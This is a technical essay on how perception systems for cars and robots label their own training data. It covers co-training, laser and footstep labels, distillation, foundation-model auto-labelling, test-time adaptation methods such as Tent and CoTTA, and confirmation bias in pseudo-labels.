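Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, worked out when two sources can train each other. They assume that every example has two views, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, such as a camera image and a lidar scan of the same object. Either view must be enough to determine the label *y*, given enough training data. The views must also be conditionally independent:

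$$P(x_1\mid x_2,y)=P(x_1\mid y)$$

This means, among objects with the same true label, one view gives no information about the other. A pedestrian who is hard to recognise in the image is then no more likely than other pedestrians to be hard to recognise in the scan.

Under these conditions, even a poor labeller is enough to start from. Suppose a camera model labels 24% of real pedestrians and 16% of poles as "pedestrian". If the street has as many poles as pedestrians, only 60% of those labels are right. But the errors are unrelated to shape in the lidar data, so every kind of pedestrian shape gets the label 24% of the time and every kind of pole shape 16% of the time. With enough examples, a lidar model can use that difference to learn to separate the two groups. Blum and Mitchell proved that a weak labeller like this can lead to arbitrarily high accuracy without any further labels, provided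 the second model belongs to a type that can learn from randomly mislabelled examples. If the camera model instead mislabels mostly thick poles, the errors depend on shape, and the lidar model learns that thick poles are pedestrians.

Their experiment trained two classifiers to recognise home pages of university courses. One used the words on a page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it. Training started with 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier added four pages to the shared training set: the one it most confidently labelled positive and the three it most confidently labelled negative. The error of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words.

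Blum and Mitchell doubted that real data often meets the independence condition exactly. Road data is unlikely to meet it, because distance and occlusion make an object harder to recognise for both a camera and a lidar. The condition is still useful for comparing sources of labels, because the closer a source comes to meeting it, the more errors its labels can correct.

### A short-range laser labels the camera image

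Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race for Stanford University in 2005, used one sensor to label data for another. *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, 2006) describes its road finder. The car's lasers could measure the ground only at close range, which limits how fast a car can safely drive. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², a car needs 12.5 metres to stop from 36 km/h but 50 metres from 72 km/h.

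The road finder extended the car's view in three steps.

1. The lasers and the car's estimate of its own position identified a patch of drivable ground just ahead.

2. The system found the same patch in the camera image and built a model of its appearance.

3. It searched the rest of the image for ground that matched the model, and marked it as drivable out to long range.

Engineers therefore didn't have to specify what a desert road looks like. The laser labels also fit Blum and Mitchell's condition well, because they were based on the ground's shape. A shadow or a change in soil colour that might cause errors with a camera should have little effect on them.

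Step 3 is the weak point because it assumes that the distant road looks like the nearby road. Where the surface changes from sand to tarmac, the system may reject good road until the lasers reach it. It can also mistake a sandbank for road if the two are the same colour. Both errors last only until the car is close enough for the lasers to supply a new label.

Cars with lidar and cameras can use the same idea for objects, but the two sensors must be carefully aligned, because a small error in the recorded angle between them shifts every distant label to the same side. Dense fog is also a problem because it degrades both sensors at once.

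### Ground the robot has already crossed

A robot can also label terrain by walking on it. *Wild visual navigation* (Mattamala, Frey et al., 2025) used this method to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to recognise ground it can cross. Tall grass is a typical difficulty because a sensor that measures shape registers it as a solid obstacle, even though the robot can walk through it.

The training signal is traction, meaning how closely the robot's actual velocity (*v*<sub>x</sub>, *v*<sub>y</sub>) matches the commanded velocity (v̄<sub>x</sub>, v̄<sub>y</sub>):

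$$v_{\text{error}}=\tfrac12\left[(\bar v_x-v_x)^2+(\bar v_y-v_y)^2\right]$$

$$\tau=\text{sigmoid}\bigl(-k\,(v_{\text{error}}-v_{\text{thr}})\bigr)$$

The score τ runs from 0 for impassable ground to 1 for easy ground. The constants *k* and *v*<sub>thr</sub> depend on the robot. With illustrative values of 20 and 0.1, a robot that is told to walk at 1 m/s and manages 0.9 m/s gives the ground a score of 0.87. If it manages only 0.3 m/s, the score is 0.05.

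The system then projects the robot's path back into images the robot took earlier, a form of hindsight labelling. To spread the labels to similar-looking ground, it uses DINO, a network already trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. DINO describes each point in an image with 384 numbers, called features, which tend to be alike for similar materials. A related network, STEGO, uses 90 numbers and also groups pixels into segments. The system averages the features within each of about 100 segments per image, and a small network learns to predict τ from these averages.

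Walking supplies few negative examples, because nobody steers the robot into a tree to find out whether it can pass. The system therefore gives all untouched segments a provisional score of zero, but reduces their weight if they resemble ground the robot has crossed:

$$L=\sum_{n\in\text{crossed}}(\hat\tau_n-\tau_n)^2+\sum_{n\notin\text{crossed}}(1-c_n)\,\hat\tau_n^2$$

Here τ̂<sub>n</sub> is the predicted score for segment *n*, and *c*<sub>n</sub> measures how familiar the segment's features are. A tree trunk has a *c* near 0, so it counts fully as impassable. Untouched grass that looks like the grass underfoot has a *c* near 1, so it hardly counts. This weighting avoids treating everything unlabelled as background.

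Training runs on the robot's own computer while a person steers the robot. In an Oxford park, the network's predictions were poor after 21 seconds, but after two minutes it could tell dirt from trees. In a wood, after two minutes of training, the robot reached all eight of its goals, some of them deliberately placed behind trees. After less than two minutes of training on a park footpath, it followed the path for 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 kilometres in three runs, with a person correcting its heading at some junctions. In the 0.5-kilometre run, which used less cautious settings, it mistook patches of mud for the path and a person had to intervene. The mud and the path had similar visual features, and the robot had not yet taken any steps that would have taught it the difference.

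Mattamala and Frey switched learning off before the footpath runs, so these results show what the system can do after a short demonstration, not after days of updating itself. They also name the traction score, which is calculated with a hand-written formula, as a limitation. In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) replace the formula with a terrain score learned from the robot's motion and body sensors, and report that what one robot learns can transfer to robots that move differently.

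Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026), in *FLINT*, compared such labels with human ones on a wheeled robot in forest and gravel terrain. They trained four versions of a small network on the same image features. Three learned from the path of an all-terrain vehicle in 104,083 recorded frames. One of these used only the strip the vehicle had driven over. The other two spread the label to the surrounding surface, one with STEGO and the other with SAM 3, a successor to SAM 2 that finds objects from a text description. The fourth learned from 2,952 images labelled by people. The robot then drove the same route of about 1.1 kilometres with each version on the same day. The last column gives the chance that a network scores a random piece of passable ground above a random piece of impassable ground, measured on a separate set of images.

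| Training labels | Autonomy (%) | Interventions | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven strip only | 87.5 | 8 | 0.639 |
| Strip spread by STEGO | 97.7 | 3 | 0.948 |
| Strip spread by SAM 3 | 99.0 | 3 | 0.956 |
| Human labels | 96.3 | 7 | 0.985 |

The clearest result is that the strip works poorly on its own. Training on it alone draws negative examples from outside the strip, so passable ground on either side can be labelled impassable. The SAM 3 version treats only the sky as certainly impassable and leaves other untouched surfaces unlabelled.

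The lead over human labels is much less certain. The difference between three interventions and seven on a single run could easily be chance. The human labels did better on the separate images, even though they came from other data sets and covered far fewer frames. Labels from experience also have their own bias. Bonilla and colleagues point out that a vehicle heavy enough to crush a bush will label bushes as passable, and a smaller robot trained on those labels may get stuck.

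### A slow, accurate network labels for a fast one

A robot cannot safely use physical contact to learn to recognise pedestrians, so outside labels for objects usually come from a larger network. Training a small model (the student) to reproduce the output of a larger one (the teacher) is called distillation. This teacher is a separate model, unlike the teacher in many test-time methods, which is a running average of the student.

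In *Online Model Distillation for Efficient Video Inference*, Mullapudi, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a small student network on live video, using the predictions of a larger teacher, Mask R-CNN, as labels. The teacher took about 300 milliseconds per frame and the student took 7. A network that small can handle the scene in front of one camera if it keeps adjusting, though it can't handle every kind of scene.

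1. At intervals, the teacher labels a frame, and the system scores the student's output against those labels by mean IoU.

2. If the score is below a target, the student trains on that frame for up to eight steps.

3. If the student then meets the target, the system doubles the interval, up to 64 frames. Otherwise it halves the interval, down to 8.

With a target of 0.9, the teacher ran on 8.4% of frames. The whole system, including training, was 7.5 times faster than running the teacher on every frame, and its mean IoU with the teacher's output was 82.5. On videos of driving and walking through busy places, mean IoU fell to 66.6 and the system was only 4.3 times faster, because objects left the view before the student could learn much from them. Copying the teacher's labels forward by optical flow was slower on these videos but more accurate, with a mean IoU of 69.3.

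All these scores measure agreement with the teacher rather than with correct labels. The teacher often confused cars, trucks and buses, so Mullapudi and colleagues merged the three into one class for training and testing. On blurred frames, the teacher's labels were sometimes bad enough to disrupt the student.

The same arrangement is now common on small devices. *DIALER* (2026) describes systems in which a large teacher labels a small fraction of incoming frames and the device's own model retrains on them. This is demanding for a drone or a dashcam. *Legilimens* (Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues, 2025) cuts the resources needed for retraining by a factor of 2.8 to 10. It keeps a base model in memory that captures what different scenes have in common, so each new scene needs only a few samples.

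*EdgeSync* (2025) runs the teacher in the cloud. It also uses the teacher's labels to measure how accurate each device's model is and to decide which one most needs retraining. A mistake that the teacher and a device's model share therefore counts as a correct answer. If both miss cyclists at dusk, the measured accuracy stays high and the misses don't trigger retraining.

### Foundation models as labellers

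Mask R-CNN could label only a fixed list of 80 classes. Newer labellers are foundation models, trained on very large and varied image collections, which can search an image for whatever a text prompt names. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues used three of them to label four well-known data sets from scratch, then trained small detectors on the results. Most of the team works for Voxel51, which sells software for managing image data.

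Labelling 3.4 million objects with one of the models cost $1.18 in rented computing time, compared with an estimated $124,092 for a commercial annotation service. On everyday web photographs, detectors trained on the machine-generated labels were nearly as good as those trained on human labels, with a mean AP of 71.5 against 75.6 on one collection and 46.0 against 49.6 on another.

On the Berkeley driving images, however, the best result was 29.8, against 43.4 with human labels. Griffin and colleagues suggest that large models suffer from domain shift too, because views from a car differ from the images the labelling models had trained on. The gap was widest for some of the most vulnerable road users. AP was at most 4.4 for both riders and motorcycles, compared with 31.3 and 32.0 with human labels. Some of the labelling models marked no riders, possibly because "rider" alone is an ambiguous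 prompt, so a better description might help.

In all 11 combinations of labeller and data set, a strict threshold of 0.8 gave the most precise labels but the worst detector. On the driving images, it cut one labeller's recall from 25% to 1.5%. Recall was the best single predictor of the trained detector's performance, whereas the *VVitCutLER* study of video labels favoured precision. The best balance between precision and recall apparently depends on how many objects the labeller misses to begin with.

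*Adapt, Label, Distill* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-training directly with labelling by a foundation model, SAM 3. In each of six specialised settings, both methods started with human labels for about 5% of the training images. In self-training, a small detector learned from those images and then labelled the rest. In the other method, SAM 3 trained on the same images and then labelled the rest for the small detector. The scores are mean AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

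| Setting | SAM 3, unadapted | SAM 3, adapted | Small detector, self-training | Small detector, SAM 3 labels | Small detector, all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste sorting | 31.2 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| Fruitjes (industrial) | 11.1 | 64.0 | 60.1 | 68.1 | 69.9 |
| Drone views | 26.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Floating waste | 18.8 | 41.1 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 50.3 |
| Pigs | 2.4 | 60.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 72.6 |
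| X-rays | 0.1 | 67.5 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 77.1 |

Labels from the adapted SAM 3 beat self-training in the four settings where SAM 3 was more accurate than the self-trained detector. On X-rays, SAM 3 was less accurate and its labels harmed the detector being trained. SAM 3's size was also not enough without adaptation. In a separate test on waste sorting with a smaller detector, its labels gave an AP of 32.7 before adaptation and 48.9 after, compared with 37.9 from self-training.

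Yang and colleagues then weighted each label by SAM 3's confidence, which added 1.4 points. They also kept doubtful boxes but gave them no weight, so that training would not treat those regions as background. This added less than 0.2 points.

### Whether large labellers make self-labelling unnecessary

A larger model's labels have two advantages over a detector's own. The larger model learned from different data, so some of its errors will differ from the detector's. If its weights stay fixed, its errors can't grow from one round of training to the next. For common objects, it may need little adaptation. On the drone images, which show mostly traffic and pedestrians, SAM 3 without adaptation scored higher than a small detector trained on every human label, though it used a higher resolution.

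SAM 3 is too slow for now to be the car's main detector. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer built for robots, it processed 2.9 frames a second, while the small detector processed 188. At 15 metres per second, a car travels more than five metres between two of SAM 3's outputs. Using SAM 3 to label video after the drive is more practical. An hour of video from one camera at ten frames a second would take nearly three and a half hours to process, which could be done overnight. Video from six cameras would take more than 20 hours, so the car would have to select frames or send them to a server.

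A larger model works from the same image as the detector, however much computing power it has. It may recognise a blurred shape that the detector misses, but it can't detect a pedestrian whom fog has hidden from the camera. In Blum and Mitchell's terms, it is a second labeller with the same view, so the two are bound to share some errors. A lidar, a footstep or a later frame supplies information that the image lacks, so tracking and hindsight labelling remain useful whichever model makes the first predictions.

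## Updating the model while it is in use

A system can use the labels it generates to train its detector overnight on stored recordings, or during the drive by updating the model after every frame or batch of frames.

| | Overnight retraining | Updating during use |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whole recordings, several times over, with hindsight labels | The current batch once, sometimes with a few recent frames |
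| Compute | Hours on a parked car or a server | A fraction of a second, on the computer that also runs the detector |
| Delay | Until the next drive | Until the next frame or batch |
| Checking | Engineers can test the new model and keep the old one if it is better | The new weights are in use before anyone has tested them |

Su, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, distinguish multi-pass from one-pass adaptation and warn against comparing methods across the two groups. Repeated passes can help a lot. Dequan Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapted a network trained on photographed house numbers to handwritten digits. Its error was 18.2% without adaptation and 12.5% when it adapted while classifying each batch as it arrived. Training on all the digits once before classifying them reduced the error to 10.0%, and 100 passes reduced it to 6.5%.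 The difference was smaller on ImageNet-C, a large set of photographs with artificial damage such as blur and fog, where the error was 44.0% when the network classified batches as they arrived and 42.3% when it trained on all the images first.

Overnight retraining is therefore better for conditions that will still apply the next day, such as a new city or sensor, but it can't help with a fog bank that the car leaves after ten minutes.

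### One update, step by step

Many online methods start with two copies of the source model, a teacher and a student. The teacher usually makes the predictions that the car acts on. For each new frame, the system goes through five steps.

1. Predict. The teacher, with weights θ′, gives every box or pixel a probability ŷ′<sub>c</sub> for each class *c*.

2. Filter. The system drops doubtful predictions or gives them less weight, using a threshold or one of its alternatives.

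3. Compute the loss. The student, with weights θ, processes the same frame, often in a blurred or recoloured version, and returns its own probabilities ŷ<sub>c</sub>. The pseudo-label loss measures how far they are from the teacher's:

$$L=-\sum_c \hat y'_c\,\log \hat y_c$$

4. Update the student. The system changes the student's weights by one small gradient step that reduces the loss.

5. Average into the teacher. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

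$$\theta'\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta'+(1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

Suppose the teacher assigns an object probabilities of 0.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "pole", while the student assigns 0.5 to each. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's pedestrian logit is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so step 4 raises that logit. The system has already output the teacher's prediction for this frame, so the update can benefit only later frames.

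Step 5 changes the teacher very slowly at the usual setting of α = 0.999. If a weight in the student jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the teacher's copy of that weight reaches 0.001 after one update, 0.095 after 100 and 0.5 after 693. At ten updates a second, it takes 69 seconds to reach 0.5 and nearly four minutes to reach 0.9. Ten bad updates in a row therefore hardly affect the teacher. It also means that after a car's 20-second drive through a tunnel, the teacher has taken on only 18% of what the student learned there.

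Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write out what the teacher consists of after *n* updates:

$$\theta'_n=\alpha^n\theta_0+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{n-i}\theta_i$$

After n updates, the source weights θ<sub>0</sub> have a share of α<sup>n</sup> in the teacher. After 10,000 updates, or 17 minutes at ten a second, that share is below one part in 20,000, and the teacher is almost entirely an average of recent students, including their mistakes. Sójka and colleagues therefore tried freezing the teacher at the source weights and using the student for the final predictions. The student can still outperform a frozen teacher because it has to reach the teacher's answer from a differently altered view of the image. On an ImageNet-C test sequence of the usual length, a simple pseudo-label loss raised accuracy from 18.0%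 to 27.3% with a moving teacher and to 28.8% with a frozen one. The difference is much larger over long runs. However, a frozen teacher limits how far the student can move away from the source model.

### Learning from certainty alone

Tent, the method of Dequan Wang and colleagues, has no teacher. Its loss is the entropy of the model's own prediction:

$$H=-\sum_c \hat y_c\,\log \hat y_c$$

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over several classes and low when one class has nearly all of it. With two classes, a prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.33. Reducing the entropy raises the larger probability, whether or not that class is correct. The method relies on the observation that, for damaged images, predictions with lower entropy are more often correct.

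Tent's loss is the pseudo-label loss with the student's own prediction in place of the teacher's. A model would learn nothing from its own output if that output were held fixed as a soft label, but Tent lets the label change with the weights. The gradient therefore includes the changes in both ŷ<sub>c</sub> and its logarithm, and with two classes the slope is zero only when the model is completely undecided or completely certain.

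A model could reduce the entropy of a single prediction to zero by giving all the probability to its top class. Tent makes this harder by training on a batch of predictions that share the same weights, so each change has to suit them all. In segmentation, a single frame already provides a batch because the model makes a prediction for each pixel. On real street scenes, a network trained on video game images scored 28.8 mIoU without adaptation and 36.4 when Tent adapted it separately to each image in ten steps.

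Many systems also filter the predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes one such method, EATA, which trains only on samples whose entropy is below a set limit. A filter can't do much if most of the model's initial predictions are wrong. When Dequan Wang and colleagues reversed their digit experiment and adapted a network from handwritten digits to house numbers, the error was 71.3% without adaptation and 79.8% with Tent.

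### Which weights to change

Tent changes less than 1% of the model's weights, all of them in its normalisation layers. A network computes many channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. A normalisation layer puts each channel's values *x* on a common scale and then adjusts them:

$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Tent recomputes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from each new batch. The only weights it updates are the scale γ and the shift β, which are first set in training. If fog halves the contrast of every image, a new σ and γ can restore the signal to its usual strength without changing what the channel responds to.

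The rest of the weights stay fixed because they are the deployed system's only remaining record of the source training data. When Dequan Wang and colleagues updated all the weights with the entropy loss, the model never outperformed the unadapted model. Updating only the last layer helped at first, but accuracy then declined.

Larger shifts in the data may require updating more of the model. In a test that moved from computer-rendered objects to real photographs, Tent reduced the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, and to 39.6% when every layer except the final classifier was updated. For object detectors, *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update* (2023) adds a step that decides whether to update, which saves computation when the system can skip an update.

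### CoTTA

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Qin Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoTTA, a method that updated all the weights without the model collapsing in the paper's tests. It follows the five steps above with two additions.

CoTTA first uses the original source model's confidence on the current image to estimate roughly how unfamiliar the conditions are. If the confidence is below a threshold, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of the image to produce the pseudo-label. It skips the averaging for familiar images because averaging sometimes made their labels worse. For street scenes, the copies are mirrored and resized by factors of 0.5 to 2. Together they contain about 25 times as many pixels as the original image, so this step takes much more computation than an ordinary prediction.

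The other addition is random restoration. After each update, every weight in the student has a 1% chance of returning to its source value:

$$W\leftarrow M\odot W_0+(1-M)\odot W$$

Here *W* holds the student's weights and *W*<sub>0</sub> the source weights. *M* is a random mask of ones and zeros, with a one for each weight to restore, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each weight is restored once every 100 updates on average, or every ten seconds at ten updates a second, so it has little time to move far from its source value. The teacher averages the student's weights over successive updates, so it also stays closer to the source model.

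On CIFAR10-C, the small damaged images described earlier, Tent had an error of 20.7% when it ran through all 15 kinds of damage without a reset, slightly worse than the 20.4% from recomputing μ and σ alone. A slowly moving teacher lowered the error to 18.3%, averaging over altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and random restoration lowered it to 16.2%.

The improvement was smaller on real roads, in the fog-to-snow test that Lee and colleagues later used for ICAT. These are the segmentation network's mIoU scores from the first round, with 400 unlabelled images per condition:

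| | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 69.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 |
| Tent | 69.0 | 40.2 | 60.1 | 57.3 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.7 |

Tent had almost no effect here, partly because this network has only one layer of the kind Tent was designed for. CoTTA gained between 0.9 and 2.7 points, with the smallest gain at night, when the source model was weakest.

### A current detector in fog

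FogTTA, which Abedi and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the same scheme to object detection, using RF-DETR, a recent transformer designed for real-time use. For each foggy image, the teacher makes predictions on two lightly altered versions, and the system merges the predictions. It keeps at most 300 boxes, drops those that score below 0.3, and removes near-duplicates. The student then trains on a heavily altered version of the image, with blurring, changed colours and erased patches. The loss gives less weight to boxes that are uncertain or fit badly. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, with a decay rate of 0.999. The system processes one image at a time and uses each image once.

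Adaptation raised the mean AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 56.1 to 57.6. A detector trained on labelled foggy images scored 60.8, so adaptation closed about a third of the gap. Earlier online methods scored at most 33.7. Most of FogTTA's lead over them comes from its newer detector, RF-DETR, which was already more than 22 points ahead before adaptation.

The test was also easier than a real drive. The fog was computer-generated, and the system adapted to foggy versions of the same images the detector had originally trained on with human labels. Because the teacher had already learned the correct boxes for these scenes in clear weather, its pseudo-labels were probably more accurate than they would be on new streets. Abedi and colleagues measured accuracy on separate validation images, but these also had synthetic fog.

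The paper describes the system as real-time but gives no frame rate. The claim concerns the teacher's predictions, which don't have to wait for the student's training. Each update still requires two teacher predictions, one student prediction and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The backward pass usually takes about as much computation as two predictions, so an update takes roughly five times as much as running the detector once.

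### Why video is harder than shuffled images

Most of the tests above used separate images, often in random order. Successive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, which interferes with normalisation. Suppose a channel that responds to vehicles averages 2 over varied street scenes, with a standard deviation of 1. In a traffic jam it reads 5, which a normalisation layer using those statistics turns into a strong signal of +3. If the layer instead takes its average from a batch of frames from the same jam, the average is also 5 and the signal becomes 0, so the layer removes the evidence of vehicles as it would a change in lighting.

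*NOTE* (2022) addresses this by correcting the source model's stored statistics separately for each image, instead of replacing them with the batch's statistics. Many newer networks avoid the problem because they normalise each image on its own.

Small batches cause a similar problem even when the images are shuffled, and a car that adapts after every frame has a batch of just one image. In tests by Sójka and colleagues, recomputing the statistics on ImageNet-C gave an accuracy of 31.4% with batches of 64 images and 26.9% with batches of 10. On DomainNet-126, where a model trained on photographs has to recognise objects in other styles of picture, accuracy was 54.4% with batches of 64 and 49.6% with batches of 10, compared with 54.7% for the unchanged model.

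Similar frames also provide little new information. For a batch of *n* frames in which any two have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 16 frames and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 1.1. The model takes as many training steps as it would on varied data, but every step fits it to the same scene. After several minutes on an empty motorway, for example, nearly every label is "background", and the updates may make the model slower to recognise the first cyclist in the next town. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) notes that online methods can struggle when the mix of classes changes in this way, and that their results often depend heavily on the settings used.

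### Training on the last 1.6 seconds

Fitting the model to the current scene can also be useful, because the next frame will probably show the same scene. Renhao Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, using a segmentation network that also fills in missing parts of an image. Both tasks share an encoder, the part that turns an image into features. Before release, the network learns both tasks on labelled still images. During use, it repeats the following steps for every frame.

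1. The system takes a sample of frames from the most recent 16, which cover 1.6 seconds at ten frames a second, and blanks out 80% of each.

2. The network fills in the missing parts, and the loss is the squared difference between its pixels and the real ones.

3. The system makes one update to the encoder and to the part that fills in images. The part that does the segmentation doesn't change.

4. The network segments the current frame with the updated encoder, and keeps the new weights for the next frame.

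The correct answer in step 2 is the image itself, so the model's classification mistakes never become training labels. Unlike Tent and CoTTA, the method can't use an existing model as it is, because the network must learn the second task before release.

The table compares training on recent frames with the alternatives. The COCO Videos scores are AP for outlining individual objects in three five-minute videos filmed by people walking around. The KITTI-STEP scores are mIoU on city driving videos. The times are for the driving videos on an A100, a data-centre processor.

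| Method | COCO Videos | KITTI-STEP | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 16.7 | 52.5 | 1.8 |
| Tent | 16.6 | 52.2 | 2.8 |
| Self-training on confident predictions | – | 54.0 | 6.6 |
| Filling in images, each frame separately | 35.4 | 52.5 | 3.8 |
| Filling in images, whole video in advance | 33.6 | 51.2 | 1.8, evidently without the training |
| Filling in images, last 1.6 seconds | 37.6 | 54.3 | 4.1 |

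Training on the last 1.6 seconds gave better results than training on the whole video, even though the whole video includes those frames and all future ones. The whole-video method also had an unfair advantage, because its training was stopped at the point where it scored best on the test.

They explain the result as a trade-off between noise and relevance. The gradient from filling in one image is only a noisy substitute for the gradient that correct labels would give. Averaging over more frames reduces the noise, but older frames may show a different place. In one of their examples, the camera is in a lecture hall. A frame from one second earlier shows the same hall, while one from 20 seconds earlier was filmed before the camera entered. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the expected extra loss from a window of *k* frames is at most

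$$\frac{1}{2a}\left(k^2b^2\eta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\right)$$

Here η is the largest difference between successive frames, *b* measures how strongly the loss depends on the image, σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the noise, and *a* describes the curvature of the loss. As the window gets longer, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the best window length is proportional to (σ<sup>2</sup>/*b*<sup>2</sup>η<sup>2</sup>)<sup>1/3</sup>. If successive frames differ twice as much, perhaps because the car is driving faster, the best window shrinks by 37%, from 16 frames to about 10. The proof requires frames to change smoothly. When Renhao Wang and colleagues shuffled the frames of the driving videos, the method did worse than no adaptation.

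On COCO Videos, most of the improvement came from adapting to each frame separately, and using recent frames added only 2.2 points. On the driving videos, adapting to each frame separately had no effect, and recent frames accounted for the whole 1.8-point gain. Ordinary self-training was almost as good on the driving videos, at 54.0, but took longer. These averages don't measure how well the adapted model handles something that wasn't in the last 1.6 seconds of video, such as a child running into the road.

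### Keeping up with the camera

At ten frames a second, a system has 0.1 seconds for each frame. Renhao Wang's network took 1.8 seconds per frame without adaptation and 4.1 seconds with it. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) proposes testing methods on a stream that continues while they process each sample, so a method that runs at half the stream's speed misses every other sample. On such a stream, a method that takes 4.1 seconds per frame would adapt to one frame in 41, and its 1.6-second window would be out of date by the time it finished.

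*Tempora* (2026) scores predictions on whether they arrive in time as well as whether they are correct. One approach it cites uses an image generator to make each input look more like the training data, and takes 810 times as long as ordinary prediction.

One way to save time is to skip updates when nothing new is happening. Modi, Noel and colleagues (2026), in *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt*, built a system that predicts the next frame and gives the actual one a surprise score:

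$$S=\log(1+v)\,(1-A)$$

The value *v* is the average difference between the predicted and actual pixels. *A* is the similarity between the network's features for the current frame and for the last frame it trained on. A shaking camera changes many pixels but few features. With *v* = 1 and *A* = 0.95, the score is 0.03. If the camera moves from a street into a shop, *A* might fall to 0.3, which would raise the score to 0.49. The system trains only if the score is at least one standard deviation above the recent average. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would train on about one frame in six.

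The system also saves time by not retraining on the whole window for each frame. When a frame leaves the window, a small update restores the network's features for that frame to what they were before the network adapted to it. This update is meant to remove the influence of old scenes without resetting the whole model.

The method scored 45.1 on COCO Videos, compared with 37.6 for Renhao Wang's, and 59.5 on the KITTI-STEP test videos, compared with 54.3. Modi and colleagues report 0.7 seconds per frame for their method and 4.1 for the older one, which probably overstates the saving. The same table lists 1.8 seconds for a network that doesn't adapt at all, and the older times match those in the earlier paper, so the timings may not come from the same set-up. Even at 0.7 seconds, the system is seven times too slow for a camera that records ten frames a second. It also has to train on each of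 the first 60 frames, which takes about 42 seconds, before it can detect what is surprising.

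## When self-training corrects errors and when it amplifies them

Whether a system updates its model overnight or between frames, it trains on some wrong labels. The updated model sometimes makes fewer mistakes than its training labels contain, as with the retrained detector that outperformed its own tracker on distant cars. In other cases it repeats the mistakes with more confidence.

### How a wrong label strengthens itself

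Suppose a detector in fog gives a signpost a score of 0.82 for "pedestrian", and the confidence threshold is 0.8.

1. Accept. The score clears the threshold, so the signpost enters the training set as a pedestrian.

2. Fit. Training raises the signpost's logit. If the logit goes up by 0.5, the score goes from 0.82 to 0.88.

3. Spread. The network responds in much the same way to similar inputs, so other foggy signposts gain too. One that scored 0.75 now scores 0.83.

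4. Repeat. In the next round both signposts clear the threshold, and the training set has two wrong labels instead of one.

Self-training lowers the scores of missed objects instead. A cyclist who scores 0.60, below the threshold, gets no label, so training treats the cyclist as background. If the logit then falls by 0.5, the score drops to 0.48 and the cyclist is harder to recover. This is how confirmation bias works, and a confidence threshold is a weak defence because it relies on scores that training has just changed.

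*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in language models that train on their own most frequent answer. If that answer is wrong, training makes it even more frequent. The most frequent answer is much more likely to be wrong on hard questions.

Correct labels also spread through steps 2 and 3. If the system correctly treats most foggy signposts as background, training on those labels lowers the score of the mislabelled one. The outcome depends on which labels dominate among inputs the network treats as similar.

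### The same method can help or hurt

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. People had labelled either 500 or 4,000 of the training images. The network supplied soft pseudo-labels for the rest and revised them after each pass through the data. The table shows the percentage of held-out images that the network misclassified.

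| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels with no safeguard | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 human-labelled images per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

Networks trained only on the human labels had error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Those figures come from a different set of images and slightly different training, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that unprotected pseudo-labels clearly helped the network that started with 4,000 labels and hurt the one that started with 500.

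The researchers checked whether wrong predictions became more certain by averaging −log *p* over the ten class probabilities *p* for every misclassified image. A prediction spread evenly over the classes gives 2.30, while one with 0.91 on a single class and 0.01 on each of the others gives 4.15. This measure rose steeply during training without safeguards, and both remedies reduced it.

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

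$$x=\delta x_p+(1-\delta)x_q,\qquad y=\delta y_p+(1-\delta)y_q$$

With δ = 0.7, an image that mixes a cat with a lorry gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 lorry". Few training targets are exactly 1, so training pushes the network less towards certainty in any label, including a wrong one.

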